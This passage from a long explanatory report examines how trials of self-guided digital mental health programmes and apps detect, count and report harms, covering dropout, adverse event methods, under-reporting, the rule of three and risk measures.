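| Left without a final depression score | 28.4% | 22% |

The odds of clinically significant deterioration were 38% lower with a programme (odds ratio 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.83). Evidence on mental health apps also suggests lower odds, but is less certain. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) found a deterioration rate of 6.7% among app users and an odds ratio of 0.79 against control groups (confidence interval 0.62 to 1.01).

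It is tempting to conclude from such figures that self-guided programmes are not harmful. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Among the people whom the trials measured, fewer deteriorated with a programme than without one.
2. The control groups show what would have happened to programme users if they had not been offered the programme.
3. If a programme lowers the overall rate of deterioration, it does not make anyone worse.
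4. Any important harm would appear as a higher score on a depression scale at the end of the trial.
5. People who left the trials fared much like similar people who stayed.

The figures support the first premise well. The others are open to objections of varying strength.

**The control group may be worse off than people outside a trial.** Control participants often wait for a promised programme, and some may put off seeking other help. If waiting does harm, the 9.1% is too high a baseline, and the programme looks protective only by comparison with people harmed by waiting. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Karyotaki and colleagues found no significant link between deterioration and the trial features they examined, and they cite another meta-analysis in which 12% of people receiving usual care deteriorated. But with only 13 trials, they could easily have missed a modest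 effect of the waiting list.

**A programme can lower the overall rate of deterioration and still harm some people.** If 91 of 1,000 people would deteriorate without a programme, and the programme prevents 53 of those cases but causes 20 new ones, 58 people deteriorate, which matches the published rate of 5.8%. The rate would be the same if the programme had caused none of the 58 cases, or if it had caused all of them and protected all 91 people who would otherwise have deteriorated. Comparing the two totals therefore cannot show how many people the programme harmed.

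Researchers can look for a type of person who does worse with a programme than without it. Karyotaki and colleagues tested age, gender, education, employment, relationship status, anxiety and initial severity, and found no such group. This makes a large, easily recognised harmed group less likely, but the study had no data on how long participants had been depressed or how many earlier episodes they had had. Kerber and colleagues found that people who deteriorated had more severe symptoms at the start and less previous outpatient treatment. These factors help predict deterioration but do not show whether the app caused it.

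**Depression scales miss other harms.** *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* (Dülsen and Baumeister, 2024) describes a trial for social anxiety in which five young people in the online treatment group reported more conflict with their parents, compared with two in the control group. These numbers are too small to show that the treatment caused the conflicts, but a depression scale would not have detected them.

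A questionnaire at the end of a trial also misses crises during it. In *Chat- and internet-based cognitive–behavioural therapy in treatment of adolescent depression*, Topooco, Berg and colleagues (2018) monitored their control group every week, and ten of its 37 members contacted a therapist because they were getting worse. Only three met the criterion for deterioration at the end. In a similar trial, *Evaluating the Efficacy of Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, nobody who completed the final assessment had deteriorated, but one participant had become so much worse during treatment that the team directed them to standard care.

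Adults who volunteer for a trial, mostly recruited from the community, are probably less likely to have a clearly worse depression score a few months later if they are offered a self-guided programme. This is useful to a health service choosing between a programme and a waiting list, but it does not show that the programmes are harmless. Even this conclusion depends on what happened to the people who dropped out.

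### People who leave the trial

More than a quarter of the programme users in the pooled trials gave no final depression score. Karyotaki and colleagues filled the gaps by multiple imputation, which uses the available information about each person to generate plausible values for the missing scores. They repeated this 100 times. The method assumed that people who left had fared like people with similar records who stayed. They acknowledge that if some left because they were getting worse, the estimate is too low.

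Repeating the analysis with only people who had final scores hardly changed the rates (6.1% with a programme and 9.1% without). This is less reassuring than it seems, because all the information about final outcomes in both analyses comes from people who answered.

A rough calculation shows how much the missing people could matter, assuming that control participants who left deteriorated at the same rate as those who stayed. The programme's advantage on deterioration would disappear if about 17% of the programme users who left had deteriorated, a little under three times the rate among those who stayed. That is high but not absurd. The difference in how many people got worse by any amount would disappear only if about 62% of the programme users who left had got worse, which is much harder to believe. People also leave because they feel better or lose interest, so the programme probably does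 have an advantage, though it may well be smaller than the published one.

In small trials, a few missing final scores can reverse the result. Topooco and colleagues randomised 70 Swedish adolescents with depressive symptoms to an online programme with weekly therapist chats or to a control group that received monitoring and general support. They defined deterioration as a rise of at least 30% on the Beck Depression Inventory, a 21-question depression scale. Among participants with final scores, one in the treatment group (3%) and three in the control group (8%) deteriorated.

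Three people in the treatment group had no final score. When Topooco and colleagues counted all three as having deteriorated, the group's deterioration rate rose to four out of 33, or 12.1%. They did not report the same calculation for the control group, where one person was missing. Counting that person as having deteriorated gives a control rate of four out of 37, or 10.8%, which removes the treatment's apparent advantage. It is unlikely that all the missing participants got worse, but without their final scores it remains possible. In the similar trial with adolescents, the same assumption raised the treatment group's deterioration rate from zero to 11%.

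The MindDoc trial was much larger, but far more people dropped out, and they did so unevenly across the two groups. After eight weeks, 41.9% of the app group and 37.9% of the control group had dropped out. Over the following four months, the app group lost another 93 people and the control group only 17. Kerber and colleagues suggest this was because control participants could get the app after completing their last questionnaire, while the app group already had it. By the end, data on adverse events came from 40.3% of the app group and 58.8% of the control group.

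Among these people, the rates of PHQ-9 deterioration after six months were almost equal, at 9% with the app and 10.1% without. But if 20% of the missing app users had deteriorated, the app group's overall rate would have been nearly 16%, while the control group's would have stayed at 10.1% if its missing participants had matched those who stayed. Depending on how many of the missing people got worse, from none to all, the rate could be anywhere from 4% to 63% in the app group and from 6% to 47% in the control group.

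Kerber and colleagues checked whether uneven dropout could explain their results on benefit. In essence, they removed either the best or the worst scores from the group that had kept more people, until the losses matched, and recalculated the difference between the groups each time. The app's average advantage on the PHQ-9 remained after this check at eight weeks but not at six months. They ran the check only on average scores, not on the figures for deterioration, suicidal thoughts or hospital treatment.

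Uneven dropout is common. *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses*, which covers 169 trials, found average dropout of 28.0% in the app groups and 23.7% in the comparison groups. Statistical methods can show how much the missing people might change the results, but researchers have to ask people why they left. Karyotaki and colleagues found that the trials they pooled had mostly not recorded the reasons. Researchers could pay everyone the same amount for the final questionnaire, whether or not they still use the app, and ask those who stop early whether they had begun to feel worse.

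## How trials look for harms and how often they report them

*The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, a 2023 review of 23 studies, includes a randomised trial of the online insomnia treatment Sleepio with 3,755 university students. The researchers recorded adverse events only when students brought them up, and reported none. Yet they also found that the treatment led to a lasting increase in mania. Establishing this required measuring mania in both groups.

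Trials can assess harms systematically, by asking about or measuring a defined harm in every participant, in the same way and at set times, or non-systematically, by waiting for participants or staff to mention a problem. This choice strongly affects how many harms a trial counts, so the count means little unless we know which method the researchers used.

### Asking everyone or waiting to hear

Participants in online trials seldom volunteer problems, and whoever hears about one still has to recognise it as an adverse event and record it. *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials* (Duggan, Parry and colleagues, 2014) cites a trial of family therapy for adolescents who used drugs, in which research assistants heard about only 30% of adverse incidents spontaneously but about 70% through structured interviews.

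Systematic methods can also disagree with one another. The 2023 review describes a study of an online course in positive psychology for 81 people with depression, in which the researchers looked for harm in several ways:

- Depression scores had worsened in 14.8% of participants by follow-up.
- 4.8% felt that they had got worse because of the course.
- The researchers recorded four adverse events, all of them drops in mood that the course might have caused.
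- On a questionnaire about negative effects, 12.2% reported at least one at follow-up, but only 1.7% blamed the course for one.
- At the end of the course, 22.6% felt that it had not taken them or their problems seriously.

An article could accurately quote either 1.7% or 14.8% as the rate of harm. The study had no control group, so none of the figures shows how much harm the course caused.

Comparing adverse event rates between products is risky because some trials look harder for harms than others. A team that asks detailed questions every week will probably find more adverse events than a team that provides an email address for reporting problems, and its product will look worse. Comparing two groups within a trial avoids this problem only if the researchers look equally hard in both. If coaches phone the treatment group every week and also record adverse events, that group will seem to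 have more of them.

When researchers ask about harms also affects what they find. Most of the early problems in the BDD-NET trial had passed after three months, so asking only then about current problems would have missed them. Among the studies in the 2023 review, some researchers asked after every session and others asked only once, after the intervention.

By the review's count, researchers actively asked about adverse events in 13 of the 23 studies. (The article's text says ten, but it gives the percentage as 57 and cites 13 studies.) Two studies were counted as recording only what participants volunteered, and eight as collecting no safety data. One of those two tested gameChange, a virtual reality therapy for people with psychosis who are afraid of going out. But Gómez Bergin and colleagues found that the gameChange team also reviewed every participant's medical notes at the end of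 the trial, which is a systematic method even though it doesn't involve asking participants.

### What each method can find

Symptom scales take the least extra work, because most trials already use them to measure benefit. Munir, Dallison and colleagues (2026), in *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, reviewed 37 studies of self-help programmes for young people, and ten of them used symptom or wellbeing scales to detect harm. A scale can pick up a gradual decline that the participant has not noticed, but it misses harms its questions don't cover and crises that begin and end between questionnaires.

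A checklist of unwanted symptoms covers a wider range of problems. In a trial of Daylight, an online programme for anxiety, the researchers asked about problems such as headaches, fatigue, dizziness and poor concentration. People using Daylight reported fewer of these than people in the control group, so the checklist also detected a benefit. The only adverse event was one person's distress at having trouble logging in to the programme. A symptom checklist might have recorded that person's anxiety, but not the login problem that caused it.

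Trials ask about suicide risk to protect participants and to measure harm, two purposes that are easy to confuse. In a trial of LifeBuoy, an app for young adults with suicidal thoughts, a score of 21 or more on a scale of suicidal thinking alerted the research team. Such alerts protect participants, but they add to the evidence on harm only if the team also publishes the number of alerts in each group.

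A Danish-style comparison of averages would not be enough here either, because attempts are what matter most.

Researchers in Denmark tested an online self-help programme with 402 adults who had suicidal thoughts. They compared average scores for suicidal thinking and also counted suicide attempts. In the first six weeks, 15 people in the programme group and 12 on the waiting list attempted suicide, and by the end of the study the total was 22 in each group.

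Some people will not answer questions about suicide honestly. Duggan and colleagues cite research on face-to-face therapy in which patients tended to hide negative reactions, and even experienced therapists rarely noticed.

The Negative Effects Questionnaire covers more of what can go wrong in a psychological treatment. *Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments* introduced the questionnaire. Its developers drew on expert consensus, patients' accounts and earlier research, then tested it on 653 people. Its 32 items fall into six groups: symptoms, quality of the treatment, dependency, stigma, hopelessness and failure. More than a third of participants had experienced unpleasant memories, stress or anxiety.

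*Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Insomnia Comorbid With Chronic Pain* explains that, for each item, respondents say whether the effect occurred, rate how badly it affected them, and judge whether the treatment caused it. The judgment about cause is the weakest part, since participants can't know what would have happened without the treatment. The same article notes that researchers have no agreed way to present the results. One team might report every negative effect and another only those that participants blamed on the treatment. In the positive psychology study, the first method gives a figure of 12.2% and the second gives 1.7%.

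German-speaking researchers often use a similar inventory, the INEP, and its online version. The protocol of *A chatbot-based intervention with ELME to improve stress and health-related parameters* shortens the INEP from 21 items to 18, partly by leaving out questions about the therapist. People can feel dismissed by a program too, as more than a fifth of the participants in the positive psychology study did, so it might be better to reword such questions than to delete them.

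The online version is a good questionnaire, but two trials use it in weak designs. *resiLIR HCP*, a trial of a resilience programme for healthcare workers, used it once, after the intervention. Under the protocol of *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of guided Internet- and mobile-based CBT*, only participants who receive the programme fill it in, so the trial will have no control figures for comparison.

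These questionnaires all depend on people noticing that something has gone wrong. Duggan and colleagues describe a case where people apparently did not, the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which gave boys at risk of delinquency either five years of supportive counselling or the usual services. Thirty years later, where outcomes differed within the matched pairs, the counselled boys had done worse, with more deaths, alcoholism and repeat offending. Yet the boys and their parents had said they appreciated the help. A satisfaction survey would have missed the harm, and a negative effects questionnaire might have too.

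Open questions are the best way to learn about harms that nobody predicted. In a study of Whitu, a wellbeing app for young people, three participants said particular exercises overwhelmed them. One felt worse after failing to name three people who could support them. In the trial of EMPOWER, the relapse-prevention app for schizophrenia, one participant usually coped by "burying things" and withdrew because the app's daily questions made this impossible. A standard checklist probably wouldn't include either experience, and both point to something the developers could change.

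However, free text can be vague. Allan, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse Events Reporting in Digital Interventions Evaluations for Psychosis*, analysed 593 written reports of adverse events and could not tell what had happened in 9.6% of them. Some reports recorded a hospital admission but not whether the reason was physical or psychiatric, which a follow-up question at the time would have clarified.

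Asking people why they dropped out can reveal harms among those who no longer answer anything else. The ELME protocol includes a questionnaire for this purpose. But asking only people who drop out is a poor substitute for asking everyone about harms, because many people who feel worse stay in the trial. Also, someone who leaves because of distress may write "no time" because it is quicker and less embarrassing.

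### How participants prefer to report problems

Lukka, Vesterinen and colleagues (2025), in *Patients prefer easy adverse event reporting*, studied 1,001 Finnish adults with depression who took part in a 12-week trial of Meliora, a therapeutic computer game. Participants could report adverse events in four ways, and 148 (14.8%) reported at least one.

| Way of reporting | What the participant had to do | People who used it |
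|---|---|---|
| Question inside the game | Answer an open question that appeared after each level | 113 (11.3%) |
| Email | Write to the study staff | 41 (4.1%) |
| Support form | Find and open a form through the main menu | 11 (1.1%) |
| Telephone | Call the staff during office hours | 4 (0.4%) |

A few people used more than one method, but the figures imply that at least 92 people reported problems only through the question in the game. Without it, the researchers would have heard from at most 56 people, unless some had switched to another method. Another 35 people reported problems only in other ways, so the question was not enough by itself.

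The title calls this a preference, which may be too strong. The question could appear up to 28 times, while the other methods required participants to act on their own initiative. Lukka and colleagues did not randomise people to different reporting methods, so they could not tell how many would have sent an email without the question. The study does support the more practical conclusion that people are much more likely to report a problem if they are asked repeatedly, at a moment when answering is easy.

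The researchers advised participants to stop playing if they had an adverse event, but the question about adverse events appeared only when someone finished a level. Anyone who stopped straight away would never have seen it again. The people most upset by the game may therefore have been the least likely to use its main reporting method. A message sent outside the game could have reached them.

The question was also a general invitation to give feedback, describe the experience and mention adverse events. It may have picked up harms a checklist would miss, but some participants probably wrote about bugs without mentioning their mood. Lukka and colleagues did not compare the reports with changes in depression scores, so the study does not show how many people got worse without reporting it.

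### How often trials report harms

Two more reviews counted how often researchers report adverse events. *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment* (Astill Wright, Monk-Cunliffe and colleagues, 2025) covers studies in which people with depression or bipolar disorder regularly recorded their mood. *Mind-body internet and mobile-based interventions for depression and anxiety in adults* (Johnson, Corrick and colleagues, 2024) covers online programmes for people with long-term physical illnesses.

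| Review | Studies | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Gómez Bergin and colleagues | 23 registered trials with a published protocol and results | 16 mentioned adverse events somewhere; six reported any in the main results |
| Munir and colleagues | 37 studies of self-help for young people, 2019 to 2024 | 12 described how they assessed adverse events; eight reported findings |
| Astill Wright and colleagues | 77 studies of mood monitoring | 15 reported adverse events; three used a validated measure of them |
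| Johnson and colleagues | 56 randomised trials in people with physical illnesses | 18 reported on adverse events, and nine of these reported none |
| *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* | 23 studies that addressed safety | 15 collected safety data; eight did not |

Lukka and colleagues cite another review, in which 55 of 171 trials of mental health apps (32%) reported adverse events. The percentages in these reviews measure different things, because some reviewers counted any mention of adverse events and others counted only results. Still, the reviews all show that reports of digital mental health trials often contain no usable information about harm.

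Trials in general may monitor and report harms less often than these figures suggest. Gómez Bergin and colleagues included only registered trials with published protocols, which are probably better run than average. The 2023 review searched for words such as "safe", "risk" and "harm", so it would tend to miss studies whose authors never considered harms. Even so, about a third of the studies it included had collected no safety data.

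In the review by Gómez Bergin and colleagues, which gives the headline figure of six out of 23, seven trials did not mention adverse events in any document. Another seven reported that there had been none, and two described adverse events as "not applicable". Both of these trials lost more people from the intervention group than from the control group, which is a good reason to think that adverse events were relevant to them.

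Few trials classified the events. Six addressed whether events were serious, and two addressed whether they were expected. The count for relatedness is four in the abstract and discussion but five in the results section. Hall and colleagues later repeated the lower figure, as 17%, but five seems more likely to be right because the results section cites each trial.

In Munir and colleagues' review, only four of the 37 studies both described how the researchers assessed adverse events and reported what they found. Eight described a method but no findings, four reported findings without describing a method, and 21 did neither. An elaborate assessment system might be excessive for the very short interventions in the review, such as a five-minute online exercise, but one question about adverse events at follow-up would not be.

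The harms a trial reports depend partly on what its researchers call an adverse event. Of the 77 mood-monitoring studies, 15 reported hospital admissions, but only three treated them as adverse events. Astill Wright and colleagues point out that researchers often see relapse and admission as an unfortunate part of bipolar disorder. That may be true of most admissions, but researchers who don't count them as adverse events are unlikely to notice when one group has more.

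The studies that did report adverse events counted them through dropout, so they missed anyone who had a bad experience but stayed in the study. Astill Wright and colleagues pooled the available figures and estimated that about 4% of participants had an adverse event possibly related to monitoring, but I would not put much weight on that estimate.

 

The 4% figure could be too high, because studies with noticeable problems may be more likely to report them. It would be too low if studies counted only dropouts.

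Researchers neglected the harms of psychological treatments long before those treatments were delivered by app. Duggan and colleagues examined trials that Britain's National Institute for Health Research funded between 1995 and 2013. None of the final reports from the 14 completed trials of psychological treatments mentioned an adverse event. In one protocol, the researchers dismissed the subject by writing, "There is no evidence that CBT is harmful." In another, the team stated that it would not record adverse events.

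When protocols did list adverse events, they often copied definitions from drug research. Of those for psychological treatments, 39% included birth defects, and only a few mentioned self-harm or distress.

The review began with a British trial of a problem-solving therapy for people with personality disorder. In 2012, the trial's monitoring committee noticed more overdoses, self-harm and suicide attempts in the treatment group. Recruitment stopped because nobody could rule out the therapy as the cause. Duggan and colleagues believe this was the first British trial of a psychological therapy to stop recruiting because of adverse events. The committee could see the difference only because staff had recorded such events in both groups.

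There are some signs of progress. Duggan and colleagues found that newer protocols were more likely to mention adverse events, and the 2023 review contrasts its results with those of a 2017 review, in which none of nine studies had assessed safety. However, the studies in Munir and colleagues' review are mostly even more recent, and two-thirds of them did not describe any safety assessment.

### What a missing report can mean

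Duggan and colleagues note that when an article does not report any adverse events, readers usually cannot tell whether none occurred, whether the researchers failed to recognise or record them, or whether they recorded them and left them out. A fourth possibility is that nobody looked for them, and each possibility calls for a different remedy.

Sometimes a trial reports no harms because none occurred. In a 2008 study, 20 people with persecutory delusions entered a virtual underground train. The researchers asked them afterwards about anxiety, nausea and disorientation, and checked again later for side effects. They found no increase in anxiety or sickness and no later side effects. A study of 20 people could easily have missed an uncommon harm, but the negative result is informative because the researchers asked about specific, plausible problems.

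According to the lists in the 2023 review, three of the eight studies that collected no safety data still reported finding no adverse events. One of them tested an online programme for people with HIV and depressive symptoms, and some of its participants had deteriorated. Johnson and colleagues include the same trial among those that reported zero events. A reviewer who only adds up published zeros will therefore count a trial that collected no safety data as evidence of safety.

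**Someone saw the event but did not record it as adverse.** In a study of an online writing programme for traumatised veterans, two people contacted the therapist in distress after an early session, but the published report gives no count of adverse events. Researchers in the Sleepio trial measured the increase in mania but reported no adverse events. The 2023 review's discussion says that all seven studies reporting no adverse events contained evidence of some, but its results section supports this for only two of the seven. The results section also lists five other studies that described such problems without calling them adverse events.

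**Someone recorded the event but did not publish it.** This is the hardest case for outsiders to detect. In a trial of Stressbusters, a computer programme for depressed teenagers, participants completed a mood questionnaire at the start of every session so staff could assess risk. But Munir and colleagues found no adverse event results in the published article.

Allan and colleagues sought unpublished records by writing to the researchers behind 169 articles on digital interventions for psychosis, and 34 sent data. Sixteen of the datasets contained no adverse events, and the other 18 contained 593 reports of adverse events. The trial researchers had judged only 29 of these events (4.9%) to be related to the intervention or the trial procedures, although information on relatedness was missing for several trials.

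These records differ from the 2023 review in some places. The review lists no adverse events for a trial of virtual reality therapy for paranoia, but Allan and colleagues received records of two deaths, neither by suicide. For an early trial of Actissist, an app for psychosis, the review lists no serious adverse events, but the shared records contain four. The trial teams did not judge any of these events to be related to the intervention, which may be why the review does not include them. The reviewers may also have overlooked mentions of them in the articles.

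Unpublished records are not always more complete than published ones. The EMPOWER team published 54 adverse events but shared only 11 with Allan and colleagues, all related to the app. Five teams shared only serious events. Four in five authors provided no data, so nobody knows whether their records would look better or worse.

### Why researchers report so little

Remote delivery makes harm harder to notice, but a lack of contact with staff does not fully explain why harms go unreported. The trials with in-person support that Gómez Bergin and colleagues examined did not report more adverse events than the others. The older British trials are stronger evidence against this explanation, because many of the treatments involved regular meetings with a therapist and the final reports on those treatments did not mention harms either.

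There is better evidence that the lack of agreed definitions matters. In the mood-monitoring studies, researchers knew about the hospital admissions but disagreed about what to call them. Eisner, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement of Adverse Events in Studies of Digital Health Interventions for Psychosis*, obtained research teams' internal procedures and found similar differences. A Spanish team counted anything detrimental to a person's recovery, while a British team counted distress only if the participant needed help from clinical services. Distress that trial staff managed themselves could therefore count as an adverse event in the Spanish trial but not in the British one.

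Many teams collected no data on harms, and unclear definitions do not explain why. Some researchers seem to have assumed that talking treatments or short self-help programmes could not do much damage. Munir and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason, and the dismissive protocols that Duggan and colleagues quote are direct evidence that at least some researchers thought so. It is not known how common this belief is today.

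Munir and colleagues also mention journal word limits and the fear that questions about harm might upset participants or put them off the programme. Neither they nor the other reviewers tested these explanations. Word limits seem a weak excuse, because most trials would need only one sentence and an online appendix. Three of the trials that Gómez Bergin and colleagues examined mentioned adverse events only in a supplementary checklist, which suggests that space was available and the subject had low priority.

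The fear of upsetting participants deserves to be taken more seriously, since extra questions are a burden and could make people dwell on their problems. Researchers could easily test it by randomising participants to different amounts of questioning and comparing their distress and dropout rates.

Developers' interests are another plausible cause. A company that hopes to sell an app has little to gain from reporting many harms, and researchers who designed a programme may be reluctant to look for its faults. But none of these reviews compared developers' trials with independent ones, so they give no direct evidence that commercial interest reduces reporting. The publicly funded British trials suggest that commercial interest is at most part of the explanation, though researchers can be attached to a therapy without making money from it.

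Legal obligations may affect monitoring more than motives do. Regulators require adverse event reporting for registered medical devices. Gómez Bergin and colleagues knew of two trials in their sample that tested such devices, SlowMo and gameChange, and both monitored harms much more thoroughly than the rest. EMPOWER, which they also praise, was a registered device too. Three trials are weak evidence, and all three involved people with psychosis. Researchers who work with this group expect hospital admissions and may be better prepared to record them. Still, it is encouraging that these teams monitored harms properly when they were required to.

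### Guidance for digital trials since 2023

The 2023 review ends with seven recommendations, one of which is that researchers decide in advance how much worsening counts as an adverse event when some deterioration is an expected part of treatment. This would prevent them from seeing a bad result and then explaining it away as a normal stage of therapy.

Eisner and colleagues produced a template that research teams can adapt. They belong to iCharts, an international network of researchers and people with experience of psychosis. They based the template on 32 documents, including procedures from 15 digital trials, and started with EMPOWER's procedure because it was the most complete. The template covers who is responsible for each step, how to classify events, and how to train staff to recognise them.

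Their guidance lists six ways to find adverse events: noting what participants mention spontaneously, watching for events in study questionnaires and interviews, searching clinical notes, asking the clinical team, asking participants open questions, and using a structured checklist. They recommend choosing a combination that suits the trial. One sample question is "Have you been admitted to hospital since we last spoke?", followed by a question about what led up to the admission. That second question would have clarified many of the vague reports that Allan and colleagues had to deal with.

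The guidance is for trials in psychosis, where participants often have a clinical team that researchers can consult, but many users of self-help apps have no such team. The guidance reflects expert judgement about existing practice, and Eisner and colleagues did not test whether trials that follow it detect more harm.

No equivalent standard seems to be established for digital mental health trials in general. Eisner and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no internationally recognised guidance on measuring adverse events in digital interventions, and in September 2026 Munir and colleagues still named the absence of standard guidance as a likely cause of poor reporting. The CONSORT harms standard applies to all randomised trials, but it mainly covers what to report, and trial teams must also decide how to look for harms. For apps that people use entirely alone, Eisner and colleagues suggest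 adding telephone calls or online surveys to ask about adverse events.

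## Rare harms and what a count of zero shows

A small trial can miss a rare harm even when researchers ask about it carefully. Suppose they ask 100 chatbot users every week whether they have attempted suicide, everyone answers honestly, and nobody has. Even if the chatbot led one user in 50 to attempt suicide, a trial of that size would have about a 13% chance of recording no attempts.

### The rule of three

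A short calculation shows how common a harm could still be after a count of zero. Let p be the chance that the harm happens to any one participant. The chance that one participant escapes it is 1 − p, and the chance that all n participants escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely it is that everyone escaped. Statisticians usually set the limit at the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

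(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if none of n people had an event, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no complications. The approximation works well for groups of more than 30.

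If none of 100 people in a trial has a particular harm, the upper limit on its rate is 3%. Drug regulators rely on the same figure. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) covers drugs for long-term use in conditions that are not life-threatening. Under this guideline, regulators accept 100 patients treated for at least a year. If none of them has a serious adverse event, regulators have reasonable assurance that no more than 3% of patients would have one in a year. They expect about 1,500 people to take the drug across all its trials, and do not expect those trials to characterise events that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

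To exclude a harm that affects one person in 10,000, researchers would need 30,000 people without a single case. Bird and Hutton (2012), in *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards*, give a range of 30,000 to 50,000, depending on whether one wants to be 95% or 99% confident. (For 99%, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6.)

The result is an upper limit, not an estimate. If a trial of 100 people using a breathing exercise records no hospitalizations, the trial alone can't rule out that the exercise puts 3% of its users in hospital, but other knowledge about breathing exercises makes that very unlikely. There is less other knowledge to draw on for a new kind of chatbot.

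The calculation also assumes that the n chances are independent. If 30 people each receive 100 replies from a chatbot and none comes to harm, the relevant n is 30 people, not 3,000 replies, because a person who is robust to one reply is probably robust to the next. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule applies to subgroups too. A trial with no events among 400 people has an upper limit of 0.75%, but if only 40 of them had ever had suicidal thoughts, the limit for people with that history is 7.5%.

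### Detecting an increase

Many of the harms that matter in depression trials also happen to people in the control group, so researchers have to detect an increase and not just a first case. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of people needed in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

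Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions harmed in the two groups, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.842 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

Suppose 1% of control participants attempt suicide and the intervention doubles this to 2%. The average of the two rates is 0.015, the two terms in the square brackets are 0.337 and 0.145, and the square of their sum is about 0.232. Dividing by 0.01², or 0.0001, gives roughly 2,320 people per group. If 28% of participants drop out, which is the average for app groups, the trial has to enrol more than 3,200 per group. Even that correction assumes that participants who are harmed are no more likely to drop out than anyone else.

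A trial needs 435 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of a harm from 5% to 10%, and about 23,500 per group if the doubling is from 0.1% to 0.2%. The Therabot trial had just over 100 people per group. With 100 per group and a control rate of 1%, the rate in the intervention group would have to reach about 10% for the trial to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

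A small trial will often find "no significant difference" in harm even when a real difference exists. Singh and Loke (2012), in *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*, warn against treating such a result as proof of safety. In the German trial of the MindDoc app, for example, Kerber and colleagues found suicidal thoughts in 48 of 211 app users (22.7%) and 75 of 307 control participants (24.4%), a difference well within the range of chance. But a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 9 percentage points fewer with the app to nearly 6 points more, so the trial did not rule out an alarming increase.

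### People, events and time

Researchers can count the people who had an event or the events themselves. Incidence is the proportion of people who had at least one event. An event rate is the number of events divided by the total time people were at risk.

The proportion of people affected and the number of events can differ widely when events recur. In *Behavioural therapy for inter-episode bipolar symptoms*, a study of 12 people, eight participants reported 35 adverse events. The incidence was 67%, but the average was almost three events per participant. In a hypothetical trial, 20 of 100 chatbot users and 20 of 100 control participants have panic attacks, with five attacks per affected person in the chatbot group and one in the control group. The incidence is 20% in both groups, but the chatbot group has 100 attacks and the control group has 20. Junqueira and colleagues ask researchers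 to state which figure they are reporting. Ideally, researchers would report both, since 80 extra panic attacks in one person could account for a difference that large.

Event rates also have a weakness, because they depend on a judgment about how long people were at risk. Bird and Hutton illustrate this with a hypothetical register of 16,202 patients treated for blood clots, 27 of whom die of a clot in the lung on the first day. If patients were at risk for the full 24 hours, the rate is 16.7 deaths per 10,000 patient-days. If they were at risk for an average of six hours, the same 27 deaths give a rate of 66.7.

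App trials face the same choice, because a participant may be enrolled for eight weeks but use the app for four days. Counting only the time spent using the app can hide harm. Suppose an app distresses 10 of its 100 users in the first week and those 10 stop using it, while the other 90 use it without distress for eight weeks. The rate is then 10 events in 730 person-weeks, or about 1.4 per 100 person-weeks, which sounds much milder than one user in ten.

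### Relative risk and risk difference

Relative risk is the proportion harmed in one group divided by the proportion harmed in the other. The risk difference, an absolute measure, is one proportion minus the other. Junqueira and colleagues illustrate both with a large trial of albiglutide, a diabetes drug. The table shows four of the harms that the trial's researchers assessed systematically, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

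| Harm | Albiglutide (4,717 people) | Placebo (4,715 people) | Relative risk | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar) | 31 | 55 | 0.56 (0.36 to 0.87) | −0.005 (−0.009 to −0.001) |
| Injection site reactions | 86 | 29 | 2.96 (1.95 to 4.51) | 0.012 (0.007 to 0.016) |
| Pancreatitis | 10 | 7 | 1.43 (0.54 to 3.75) | 0.001 (−0.001 to 0.002) |
| Thyroid cancer | 0 | 0 | cannot be calculated | 0 (−0.001 to 0.001) |

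A relative risk of 0.56 means that severe hypoglycaemia was 44% less common with the drug, but the risk difference of 0.005 means that only about five fewer people in every 1,000 had it. If 40% of the placebo group had been affected, the same relative risk would have meant 176 fewer people in every 1,000. The 43% increase in pancreatitis reflects three extra cases among more than 9,000 people.

CONSORT Harms 2022 recommends reporting both the relative risk and the risk difference, but prefers the risk difference for rare events. A relative risk can make a tiny difference look dramatic, and it is undefined when the comparison group has no events. The risk difference for thyroid cancer still has a confidence interval, so readers can learn something from the zeros.

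A drawback of preferring risk differences is that they depend heavily on how common the harm already is among the participants. If a chatbot doubled the risk of a suicide attempt, it would add one attempt per 1,000 people in a group with a baseline risk of one in 1,000, but 100 per 1,000 in a group with a baseline risk of one in ten. Applying the first figure, from a low-risk trial, to high-risk users would badly underestimate the danger. Small differences also add up when a product is popular, since a risk difference of 0.001 means 1,000 more people harmed per million users.

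Trials of digital interventions can easily report absolute differences, as Matsumoto and colleagues did for deterioration.

### When a zero is informative

When a study reports zero adverse events, Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, recommend asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many people they studied and for how long. If an article does not mention adverse events at all, Loke and colleagues consider it safest to assume that nobody looked for or recorded them.

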